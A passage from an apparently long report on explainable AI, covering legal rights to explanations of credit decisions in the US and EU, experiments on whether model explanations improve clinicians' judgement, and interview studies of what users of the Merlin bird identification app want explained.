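Lenders that use black-box models must still give applicants specific reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. A lender that told an applicant only that its algorithm was too complex to explain would still break the rule. But applicants and courts can no longer rely on the bureau's statement on this point, and the bureau may be less likely to act.

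On 22 April 2026, the bureau published a major revision of Regulation B. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, none of which concerns notices of refusal. The change that matters most for models effectively ends liability under the Act for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking policy harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The other two narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports consumers' lawyers, strongly criticised the revision in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

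This changes what the federal regulator needs to understand about a model. Statistics showing that a lender refuses one racial group more often are no longer enough to establish a violation of the Act, but evidence that the lender deliberately treated people differently still matters. A counterfactual in which changing only the applicant's race reverses the decision might help provide that evidence, although Wachter and colleagues caution that a decision's dependence on race does not always prove unlawful discrimination.

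### A dispute over a €10 phone contract

In the European Union, people's rights to an explanation come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, they can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Under Article 15, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

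Lenders often buy credit scores from other companies. In a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The court thus rejected the argument that a scoring company only calculates numbers and decides nothing.

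In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what the applicant is entitled to know. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. So she had reason to ask whether the decision was correct, as well as why the company had made it.

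Dun & Bradstreet told her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the ruling, although the company had given her no further information. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what she would need. The expert's list included:

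- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value that she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate. Verifying a score takes much more information than understanding it. The list would have exposed the formula and perhaps other people's data.

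The CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years after the woman's first victory. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, quotes the judgment's main requirement, which is that the company explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles" that produced the actual result. The explanation must also enable her to challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, because most people could not understand it.

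The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the judgment does not require companies to choose changes that the customer can make, so it does not give her a right to useful advice.

The judgment also settled an old dispute. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appeared only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding introduction. BEUC reports that the CJEU has now recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" under Article 15.

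### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right does not cover decisions in which a loan officer treats the model's output as one consideration among several, because those decisions are not fully automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) could cover them. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

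Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness. But Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it.

Article 86's starting date is unclear. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the timetable as the EU amended it in July 2026. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions, so on a literal reading it already applies. However, the rules for classifying systems in Annex III as high-risk, and most of the duties attached to them, do not apply until 2 December 2027. According to Holistic AI's *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were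 not ready.

A refused applicant could argue in December 2026 that Article 86 is in force and that Annex III lists credit assessment. The lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended text does not settle which is right. Even after December 2027, some applicants may have no claim, because under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities are an exception and have a later deadline.

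BEUC wants official guidelines that would fill some of these gaps. It proposes that organisations explain significant decisions without being asked, and that any organisation that thinks it owes no explanation say why within a short deadline. It also wants explanations to contain enough information for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain to a regulator.

### Trade secrets and gaming

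Companies have two main arguments for keeping their models secret. Competitors might copy a model that was expensive to build, and applicants might game it by changing their data to get a better score without becoming more likely to repay.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out such a blanket refusal. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), companies must instead submit the information they claim is secret to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This allows an independent body to check the score without publishing the formula. The process is slow, though, and the customer may have to trust a check that she cannot repeat.

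Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactuals partly because they reveal much less than a formula would. This is true of a single counterfactual, but several together can reveal much more. The loan formula gives the applicant three ways to qualify: $34,000 more income, $18,000 more income with a debt ratio of 10%, or 3.4 more years in the job. Each describes an applicant with a score of exactly zero. A competitor who knew that the score was a weighted sum of these three features could work out from the three examples whom the lender approves.

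Copying a more complicated model would take many more examples, but a competitor could collect them automatically from an online "what if" tool. The lender could reduce this risk by limiting how many questions each applicant can ask. That would be a small inconvenience for most applicants, who need to explore only a few changes.

Gaming is a danger mainly when applicants can change a feature without changing their real situation. An applicant who permanently pays off a debt has probably become a safer borrower. One who moves the debt into a relative's name until the loan comes through gets the same improvement in their score without becoming safer. A lender can check for some of these tricks, or stop using features that are easy to fake. Secrecy gives weaker protection, because brokers and experienced borrowers may learn what works while other applicants don't.

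These arguments are stronger against publishing a whole formula than against giving one person her reasons. American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, and they still use credit scores. The applicant in the example could correct the record once she learned that the lender thinks she has been in her job for one year. She wouldn't need to know how many points each year is worth.

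## Clinicians at the point of decision: whether reasons improve judgement

A clinician in intensive care may have only minutes to act on a prediction, and reading an explanation takes some of that time. Clinicians have still told interviewers that they want a model's reasons. In most experiments, though, adding reasons to a prediction has improved people's decisions little or not at all, and has rarely protected them from wrong predictions.

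### What clinicians said they wanted

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want* (2019). The six from intensive care imagined an unexpected alarm that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest. The four from the emergency department imagined a patient who looked well but whom a model had ranked as high risk.

The clinicians wanted to know which features had driven the prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decision to patients and colleagues. One senior emergency clinician said that if a model departed from the usual protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous". Those in intensive care also wanted to see what change in the patient had led to the prediction.

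The clinicians were less interested in seeing similar past patients, which might help with a difficult diagnosis but not in an emergency. They also needed explanations they could act on. Age may matter a great deal to a prediction, but highlighting it is pointless if the clinician would do the same for a patient of any age.

The clinicians also wanted things other than the model's reasons. They asked for a certainty score, and some suggested showing an alert only when the model was very sure, because staff tire of alarms when there are too many. They would accept an imperfect model if they knew where it fell short, for example because it lacked part of a patient's history. They would keep using a tool only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients. One senior clinician saw little need for long explanations, assuming that if something was on a computer, "somebody had already figured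 it out".

These were clinicians who already knew something about machine learning. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, asked six Dutch paediatricians who had no experience of diagnostic software. The paediatricians read about a fictional seven-year-old with signs of ADHD, then rated 20 kinds of information that a program might give with its diagnosis. Seven kinds scored 4 or 5 out of 5 from everyone, whether or not the program agreed with them:

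- the patient information that the program used
- the evidence for its diagnosis
- the evidence against it
- other possible diagnoses
- how certain the program was
- what further information would make it more certain
- how well it had done on similar cases

The paediatricians expected to need less explanation once they knew the program, but thought they would still want to know how certain it was and to see the evidence on both sides. Their ratings don't help much in deciding what to leave out, since each of the 20 items got the top score from at least one paediatrician.

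### Reasons, evidence, track record and limits

If the cardiac arrest alarm goes off for a boy who looks stable, a clinician who asks "Why should I believe this?" could be asking for any of four things.

| What the doctor wants | An answer she might get |
|---|---|
| The model's reasons | His falling blood pressure raised the score most |
| Evidence about the patient | His blood pressure over the past hour, and a fresh reading |
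| Proof of validation | Of the last 100 children here with this alarm, 30 had a cardiac arrest |
| Knowledge of where the model fails | It is unreliable for children who have just had heart surgery |

Only the model's reasons call for a method such as SHAP, and an explanation of those reasons can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. If a boy's blood pressure sensor has slipped, the explanation may correctly show that the low reading raised his risk score, but the alarm is false, and the doctor will discover this by measuring his blood pressure again. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues that clinicians need to know a system's intended use, limitations, uncertainty and evidence to decide whether to trust a prediction, check it or reject it.

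### Clinicians who could not say in advance

Asking clinicians what explanations they need may not work. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, spent 18 months following a Norwegian team whose model estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers asked hospital clinicians what explanations would make them trust the model, but the clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups.

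The team showed three clinicians the model's prediction without an explanation and waited for questions. The clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided what to do next, so that it would not affect the babies' care. For the first baby, they agreed with the prediction and asked nothing. For the second, the model predicted a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video.

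The developers had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement. One clinician replayed a ten-second clip until the other two saw the signs she had seen. This gave the developers the idea of plotting the predicted risk for each five seconds of video. The third baby's overall predicted risk was 8%, and the graph rose in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed that part, noticed a clenched fist, and said that a clenched fist without other signs was usually a coincidence.

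They disagreed sharply with the model only about the eighth baby. The model predicted a 76% risk, but they thought the risk was low. The specialist wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and carried out a standard assessment of the baby's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The graph shows the model's output for shorter pieces of video, but not why the model rated a clip as worrying. It surprised the developers, who had expected to need LIME, SHAP or heat maps. It gave the clinicians a quick way to find the evidence about the patient and judge it themselves. Whether this made them more accurate is unknown, because there were only nine babies and clinicians usually can't diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence until a child is one or two years old.

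The graph is also less useful when the model misses the signs throughout a video. It directs attention to clips that the model rates as risky, so in that case the clinician has no particular clip to replay.

### 457 clinicians and a biased model

The largest of these tests on clinicians is a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

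The clinicians first assessed two patients without a model and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six patients with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see explanations as well, while the other 231 saw only predictions.

The explanations were heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have no bearing on whether someone has pneumonia.

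| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard model did good. According to The Hospitalist, the harm came mainly from a fall in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

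Heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could therefore be a small harm or a useful benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not fully reverse the loss. With the standard model, the heat maps may have added a point or two of accuracy, but the two intervals overlap so much that the maps may have added nothing.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had chosen explanations they considered obvious, and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. But to do so, a clinician has to realise that the model is responding to the bones, that it is using them as a sign of age, and that age is not enough to diagnose pneumonia. The clinician must still make the diagnosis unaided, because a prediction made for a bad reason can be right.

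Clinicians might be more careful with real patients than in an online survey, or have less time to study a heat map. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and other specialists might understand the heat maps better.

### Later experiments

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their model compares parts of an image with parts of its training images, much like the bird network Rudin describes, and shows the matches as its explanation. Each clinician assessed 65 images without the model, then 65 with its predictions, then 65 with predictions and explanations.

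The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions, and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and practice may have contributed to it, since the stages always came in the same order. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done better to copy it.

Individual clinicians varied widely around these averages. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved, but neither age nor experience predicted who would improve. As a group, the clinicians were slightly more confident with explanations but not measurably more accurate.

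*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar experiment with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, then to 88.5% with heat maps. Again, the second gain was not statistically significant.

More favourable results are weaker evidence of better judgement if the model was never wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the improvement named in its title, but its participants saw only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with the model will raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no real content. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study that provides better evidence because clinicians received both right and wrong recommendations.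 Explanations helped them overall to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. The review also found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on the model when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

Explanations written by large language models are especially reassuring. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe long written explanations that seem plausible without examining their logic. In the experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Written explanations made people follow the model more, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

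Explanations that help some people may mislead others. Cau and Spano (2025) looked at cases in which a model was wrong and had low confidence. Explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do. This is the opposite of what one might have expected, and a reason not to assume that thoughtful users will be safe from over-reliance.

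### What the studies add up to

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. Haag expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

People given predictions and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. Their advantage over people given only predictions was just 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 54th percentile, so most of the benefit came from the predictions.

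Even the 0.09 may be too high. The advantage was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The advantage was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could be due to chance. Haag measured only accuracy, not whether explanations save time or help people justify a decision.

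*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the usual experiment gives explanations little chance to work. It reanalyses 74 studies to see whether people working with a model did better than the better of the two alone. A typical study gave participants 30 cases in one session and never told them the right answers, so they could not learn when to trust the model.

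In studies with explanations but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 on a similar scale. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. One reading is that people can learn from explanations, for example that the model tends to be wrong when it relies on a certain feature, but only if they find out when it was wrong.

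This idea is promising, but little evidence supports it. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned participants to receive it or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Explanations that a clinician can check

An explanation is most likely to help when checking the answer with it takes much less effort than working the answer out from scratch. The five-second graph let clinicians replay a short clip instead of the whole video, and they were experts at judging what they saw in it. Sporsem and colleagues point to a similar practice in radiology, where a program marked suspicious areas of a scan and radiologists examined those areas themselves.

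Feature attributions can work the same way. If an attribution lists "low blood pressure", a doctor can repeat the measurement in a minute. "Age 81" is just as easy to confirm, but confirming it doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia. A checkable explanation has to point to something that is relevant to the decision and that the user is able to judge. The sonographers could see which training images the model had matched, but they had no training in estimating a fetus's age by eye, so they would have struggled to judge whether a match was good.

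Sporsem and colleagues link their findings to Tim Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI", in which a program gives evidence for and against several possibilities instead of recommending one and defending it. This fits the paediatricians' wish to see evidence against a diagnosis as well as for it. But it takes more effort, so it suits a clinic better than a cardiac arrest alarm.

### Can validation replace explanation?

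If explanations do so little at the bedside, hospitals might do better to focus on testing models. Nicolson and colleagues quote earlier researchers who called rigorous validation "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability". Supporters of this view often compare models with drugs. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials show that it is effective. On this view, doctors should judge a model as they judge a drug, by how well it performed, in which patients, and with what harms.

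*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* discusses the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low risk. Ordinary validation would not have exposed this mistake, because asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive treatment as those in the training data.

Supporters of validation can answer that this was the wrong test. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, and the equivalent for a model is a trial comparing patients treated with and without its advice. This is fair, but few hospitals could run such a trial for every model, and a good average result could hide harm to a small group such as asthmatics. A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas a model can become less accurate when a hospital changes its equipment, treatments or mix of patients, so someone has to keep testing it.

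Validation also gives an error rate across many patients, but a clinician has to decide about one. She may know that a sensor has slipped or a record is out of date, and she can use the model's reasons to check whether that affects the prediction.

The asthma case strongly supports letting someone inspect a model, though not necessarily the clinician on duty. Jabbour's participants had explanations that pointed to a serious fault, but most of the damage to their judgement remained. Jabbour recommends careful validation to find biased behaviour before a model reaches patients. The people who validate models have time to look for patterns across many cases, and they can use explanations to decide which groups of patients to test separately.

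### What clinicians relied on with a sepsis alert

Some hospitals already use automatic alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite reports that clinicians at one academic hospital became less willing to use such a system because many alerts came without any change in the patient that called for action, even though experts had agreed on the alert threshold. These clinicians judged the system by whether its alerts matched what they found at the bedside. The Toronto clinicians said they would decide whether to keep using a model in the same way.

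Personal experience is a reasonable test of an alert, but it can make a correct one seem wrong. An alert that comes before the symptoms looks false to a clinician who examines the patient straight away. If she treats the patient anyway and sepsis never develops, she can't tell whether the treatment prevented it or the alert was wrong. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback. A clinician who sees only a few such patients may get only that kind.

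## A bird identification app: what everyday users wanted

A birdwatcher can often check an identification app's answer within a minute by looking at the bird. She also chose to use the app, and little depends on the answer, so her questions about the model may differ from those of a clinician or a loan applicant.

Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Users upload a photo or recording, optionally with the place and season, and get a list of likely species with reference photos and sounds. According to The Spokesman-Review's *App-driven birding attracts flocks of enthusiasts to Colombia*, nearly 40 million people have installed Merlin, and 16.3 million actively used it in 2025. The app gives users little information about how it works.

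### Twenty users and their curiosity

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 Merlin users for about an hour each. They recruited online and used a screening survey to find users with every combination of knowledge about birds and AI.

| Knowledge of birds | Low AI knowledge | Medium AI knowledge | High AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 1 |
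| High | 2 | 3 | 2 |

People with low bird knowledge were complete or recent beginners, while those with high knowledge had watched birds for many years or worked with them. Participants' knowledge of AI ranged from two people who didn't know Merlin used AI to people who worked with or studied AI every day.

Participants took a survey adapted from the IBM question bank and said they were curious about almost everything on it. But when interviewers asked what they would do to get the answers, half said they wouldn't go far out of their way. One preferred not to know because that would "ruin the mystique".

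Three of the five AI experts were curious enough to contact the developers or experiment with the data themselves. Three other users were so keen on birds that they wanted to know how the app handled difficult cases, such as mockingbirds, which imitate other species. None of these three had a high level of knowledge about birds, and one was a beginner, so enthusiasm may matter more than expertise. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), a study of what passengers ask about self-driving cars, also found a connection between people's knowledge of AI and the information they needed.

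### Information they could use

When discussing how they used Merlin, all 20 participants said they wanted information that would help them get better results from it. They said this before seeing any explanations, and their wish for such information was the study's central finding.

Eight users wanted to know the app's level of confidence in its answer. Another suggested that Merlin could name the family, such as wrens, when its confidence in the species was low. When several birds sing at once, users can't easily tell which song goes with which name, so one user wanted the app to mark the relevant seconds of the recording. Others wanted it to specify the type of call, since one species may have separate songs, alarm calls and juvenile calls.

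Users also wanted to know what Merlin could and couldn't do, and some had tested it by playing it other animals' sounds or imitating birds themselves. Two changed one thing at a time, for example by shortening a recording or removing the location, to see whether the answer changed. The newspaper column *Why you shouldn't rely on this popular birding tool* (Duchesne, 2026) describes a similar attempt to work out why some of Merlin's guesses are wrong.

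Much of this information doesn't require a method for explaining the model. Developers could provide a confidence score, test results for difficult species, or advice on recording.

### Four kinds of explanation

Kim and her co-authors had no access to Merlin's models, so they made mock-ups of four kinds of explanation and told participants that these did not show how Merlin worked. They showed the mock-ups alongside three real outputs: a correct identification, a mistake that an experienced birder might make, and one that no person would make.

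**Heat maps** colour the parts of a photo that most affected the output. Grad-CAM, a popular method, uses the features that a late layer of the network detects in each area of the photo. It measures how strongly the score for a species changes with each feature, then colours the areas where the features that raise the score are strongest.

Some users found the heat maps attractive and immediately clear, while others found them confusing. Ten complained that the maps were too coarse, often because they highlighted the whole bird. Users also objected that the maps didn't show why an area mattered or how to take a better photo. One user thought the heat map showed why Merlin had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren, because it didn't highlight the white eyebrow that distinguishes the marsh wren. But the map was a mock-up that did not come from Merlin's model, so it could not show what caused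 the mistake.

**Example-based explanations** show the training photos that most influenced the output. One method estimates how the output would change if a photo had counted slightly more in training. Participants agreed that examples were easy to understand, and some liked comparing the photos themselves. But many thought the examples added little to the reference photos already in the app, and they couldn't tell which features had influenced the output.

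One expert in both birds and AI worried that beginners would confuse similar species because they wouldn't know which small difference to look for. A 2025 review, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, gives this concern some support. It describes research in which examples often made people rely more on a model, even when it was wrong, without significantly improving their performance.

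**Concept-based explanations** list named features, such as "long beak" or "white body", each with a positive or negative weight. Some networks detect the concepts first, then use them to score each species. Other methods take a trained network and look for a weighted sum of concepts that matches its outputs.

Users liked the lists because birders identify birds in much the same way. Users could also check each item and reject an identification based on red feathers if the bird had none. But they found the concepts too general and wanted birders' terms, such as "wingbar" or "rump". Seven asked for numbers that were easier to understand. One of them didn't know whether a weight of 1.7 was good, and another tended to stop paying attention to numbers after a while.

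**Prototype-based explanations** draw boxes around parts of the user's photo and show a similar part of a training photo beside each one. They come from networks like the bird classifier that Rudin describes, which learns typical image parts, called prototypes, during training and compares each new photo with them.

Fourteen of the 20 users named prototypes as a favourite. They complained mainly that the boxes would clutter a phone screen and that some matches were unclear or uninteresting. For example, few species differ noticeably in their feet.

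### Why users preferred parts

Concept and prototype explanations both divide an identification into parts, which is how birders reason and teach each other. A user can check a wing or a beak separately and remember it for next time. Most users preferred prototypes to concepts because the boxes showed them where to look and they didn't need to know the terms.

Kim and colleagues propose combining the two. The app would draw a few boxes on the photo, and tapping one would show the matching prototype with a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". They would choose the prototypes together with birders and leave out dull ones such as feet. This would make the explanation more useful for learning, but less faithful if the network relies on feet. To avoid that, the developers would have to retrain the network without those prototypes, not just hide them.

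Two participants asked whether the app would really identify birds the way the mock-ups suggested. An explanation that resembles a birder's reasoning can be easy to follow even if the network works differently.

### Trust, learning, better photos and feedback

Seven users said they would use explanations to decide when to trust Merlin. They would trust it more if an explanation showed that the important areas were on the bird, and less if it matched two parts that looked different to them.

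Fourteen participants wanted to learn to identify birds themselves. One pointed out that beginners usually learn from experienced birders, but not everyone has the chance to meet one. Kim's team cites two earlier experiments in which explanations helped students learn to distinguish birds, although the students had to choose between only two species at a time. Learners may also remember the app's mistakes, and one participant feared that a convincing explanation would make people more likely to believe a misidentification.

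Four users wanted to know how to give the app better photos or recordings. One already chose clear side views and increased the contrast of dark pictures before uploading them. The heat maps and examples disappointed some of these users because they showed what had influenced one result but not what to do differently.

Three AI experts wanted to help the app's developers by reporting its mistakes. If a prototype box covered part of a tree, for example, the user could tap it and report that it wasn't part of the bird. Researchers later tried something similar for *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025). They added misleading patches to training photos of birds and asked people to remove the prototypes that the network had learned from the patches. The researchers identified 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes as clearly faulty, which suggests that such feedback might require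 checking many prototypes to find a few faulty ones.

These counts come from open conversation, so they include only people who raised a point themselves, and others might have agreed if asked. Participants said how they intended to use the explanations, but nobody used them while birdwatching.

### How users judged Merlin without explanations

*Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim et al., 2023) describes the same 20 people's trust in Merlin. Most thought, from their experience with the app, that it was right at least nine times out of ten. They also trusted it because of the Cornell lab's reputation.

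They were more careful with individual answers. Many trusted an answer less if the species was rare in the area or the bird was one of the small brown ones that even experts confuse. Some compared the bill in their photo with one in a reference photo, or played reference calls until one matched. Others looked for the bird they had heard, or asked more experienced birders. Four disregarded answers they couldn't confirm.

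Three beginners said they knew too little to judge whether the app was right. One had never noticed a mistake but realised they might not recognise one. Beginners have the most to gain from part-based explanations, but they may also be the least able to tell when a part is wrong.

The researchers also asked about higher-stakes situations, such as a vet needing to know a sick bird's species in order to treat it. Some users would have tried Merlin, with further checks, but others doubted that it would recognise a sick or very young bird. One AI expert assumed that Merlin's training photos included no sick birds. Checking this assumption would require information about the training data, which none of the four explanations provides.

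### Explanations in working systems

Real explanations can be less tidy than mock-ups. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated the prototypes that a working network had learned from medical images, and found about 88% of those for malignant cases good enough, but only half of those for benign cases. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), 54 people helped to identify and split prototypes for birds, cars and pets that mixed several visual features.

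Wildbook, a set of online tools for recognising individual animals such as whales and snow leopards, has offered heat maps for years. For *Transparency in the Wild* (2024), Turri, Morrison and colleagues interviewed five users, read 362 posts on its forum and met regularly with the developers. The developers used heat maps to find faults in their models. Many users didn't know that the maps existed, and those who did sometimes found them misleading. Users usually confirmed a match by comparing the animals' markings themselves.

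Wildbook also gives each possible match a score, much as some Merlin users had requested. Such a score helps people decide when to trust an answer only if they know what it means, and some users mistook it for a probability. The scores only measure similarity, and their scale varies between algorithms. One user asked whether a score of about 5 meant 50% confidence.

Wildbook's users, whose results can influence conservation policy, also had practical questions, including which photos would work and which algorithm to choose. This supports the main finding from Merlin.

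### Do explanations by parts improve identification?

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested working concept-based networks on members of the public. In one experiment, 342 people sorted photos of sparrows into two species. In another, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The researchers used only six concepts per task, such as "striped chest", and chose bird photos in which all six were clearly visible.

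| What participants saw | Correct, sparrows | Correct, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 73% | 76% |
| The model's answer | 79% | 81% |
| The answer and its concepts | 82% | 83% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

In both experiments, the advantage of seeing concepts over seeing only the answer was too small to distinguish from chance. About a third of the group who could change the concepts never did. Excluding these people raised that group's accuracy in the sparrow experiment to 86%, just enough for a statistically significant advantage over people who saw only the answer. The people who changed concepts may have been more motivated. But excluding the others made no such difference in the email experiment, where the concepts, such as "time pressure", were more open to interpretation.

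The results suggest that concepts help most when the task is unfamiliar, the features are easy to see and people are willing to use the controls. Keen birdwatchers may well be willing to use them, but a phone app covering thousands of species would need many more than six concepts. Bogani's team gave participants no feedback on their answers, so the experiments don't show whether explanations help people learn.

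Prototypes may help people predict a model's mistakes. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a study with two groups of 25 people, in which prototypes helped users anticipate when a program would fail at a driving game but did not make them more confident overall.

Giving people more controls can also confuse them. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues showed 24 people mock-ups that explained bird identifications using heat maps, concepts and prototypes. Sixteen found the fixed list of concepts confusing. They liked labels that appeared when they pointed at part of the bird. They could also change six of the bird's features, such as its wing colour, and see the new prediction. Twenty found this useful for understanding the model, but 12 found it overwhelming, since six features with two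 options each gave 64 combinations. Most people undid each change before trying another, so the researchers suggest allowing only one change at a time.

Even a clear explanation leaves some questions unanswered. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports interviews in which people looked for more information in an explanation than it contained. The researchers asked them four questions about a model, and no single explanation could correctly answer all four.

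### When a wrong name matters

Everyone in Kim's study was an active user of Merlin, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who tried the app and gave up. Several said they lost nothing material when Merlin was wrong, though many found mistakes disappointing. Two worried about reporting false sightings, which could harm research and conservation.

One of Kim's participants warned that explanations might make users more certain of a wrong identification, and that the errors could build up if the app relied on users to check its data. That concern has become more pressing. Pal (2026), in *Merlin bird ID app is now eyeing a global database*, reported in July that Merlin's identifications would soon go into eBird, the Cornell lab's database of sightings, which researchers use to monitor bird populations. Coleman (2026), in *My favorite bird identification app will soon feed a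 huge biodiversity database*, welcomed the chance for millions of users to contribute. But beginners who can't tell whether Merlin is right can't check its identifications, however clear the explanation.

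## Doctors and policy analysts: questioning a model in conversation

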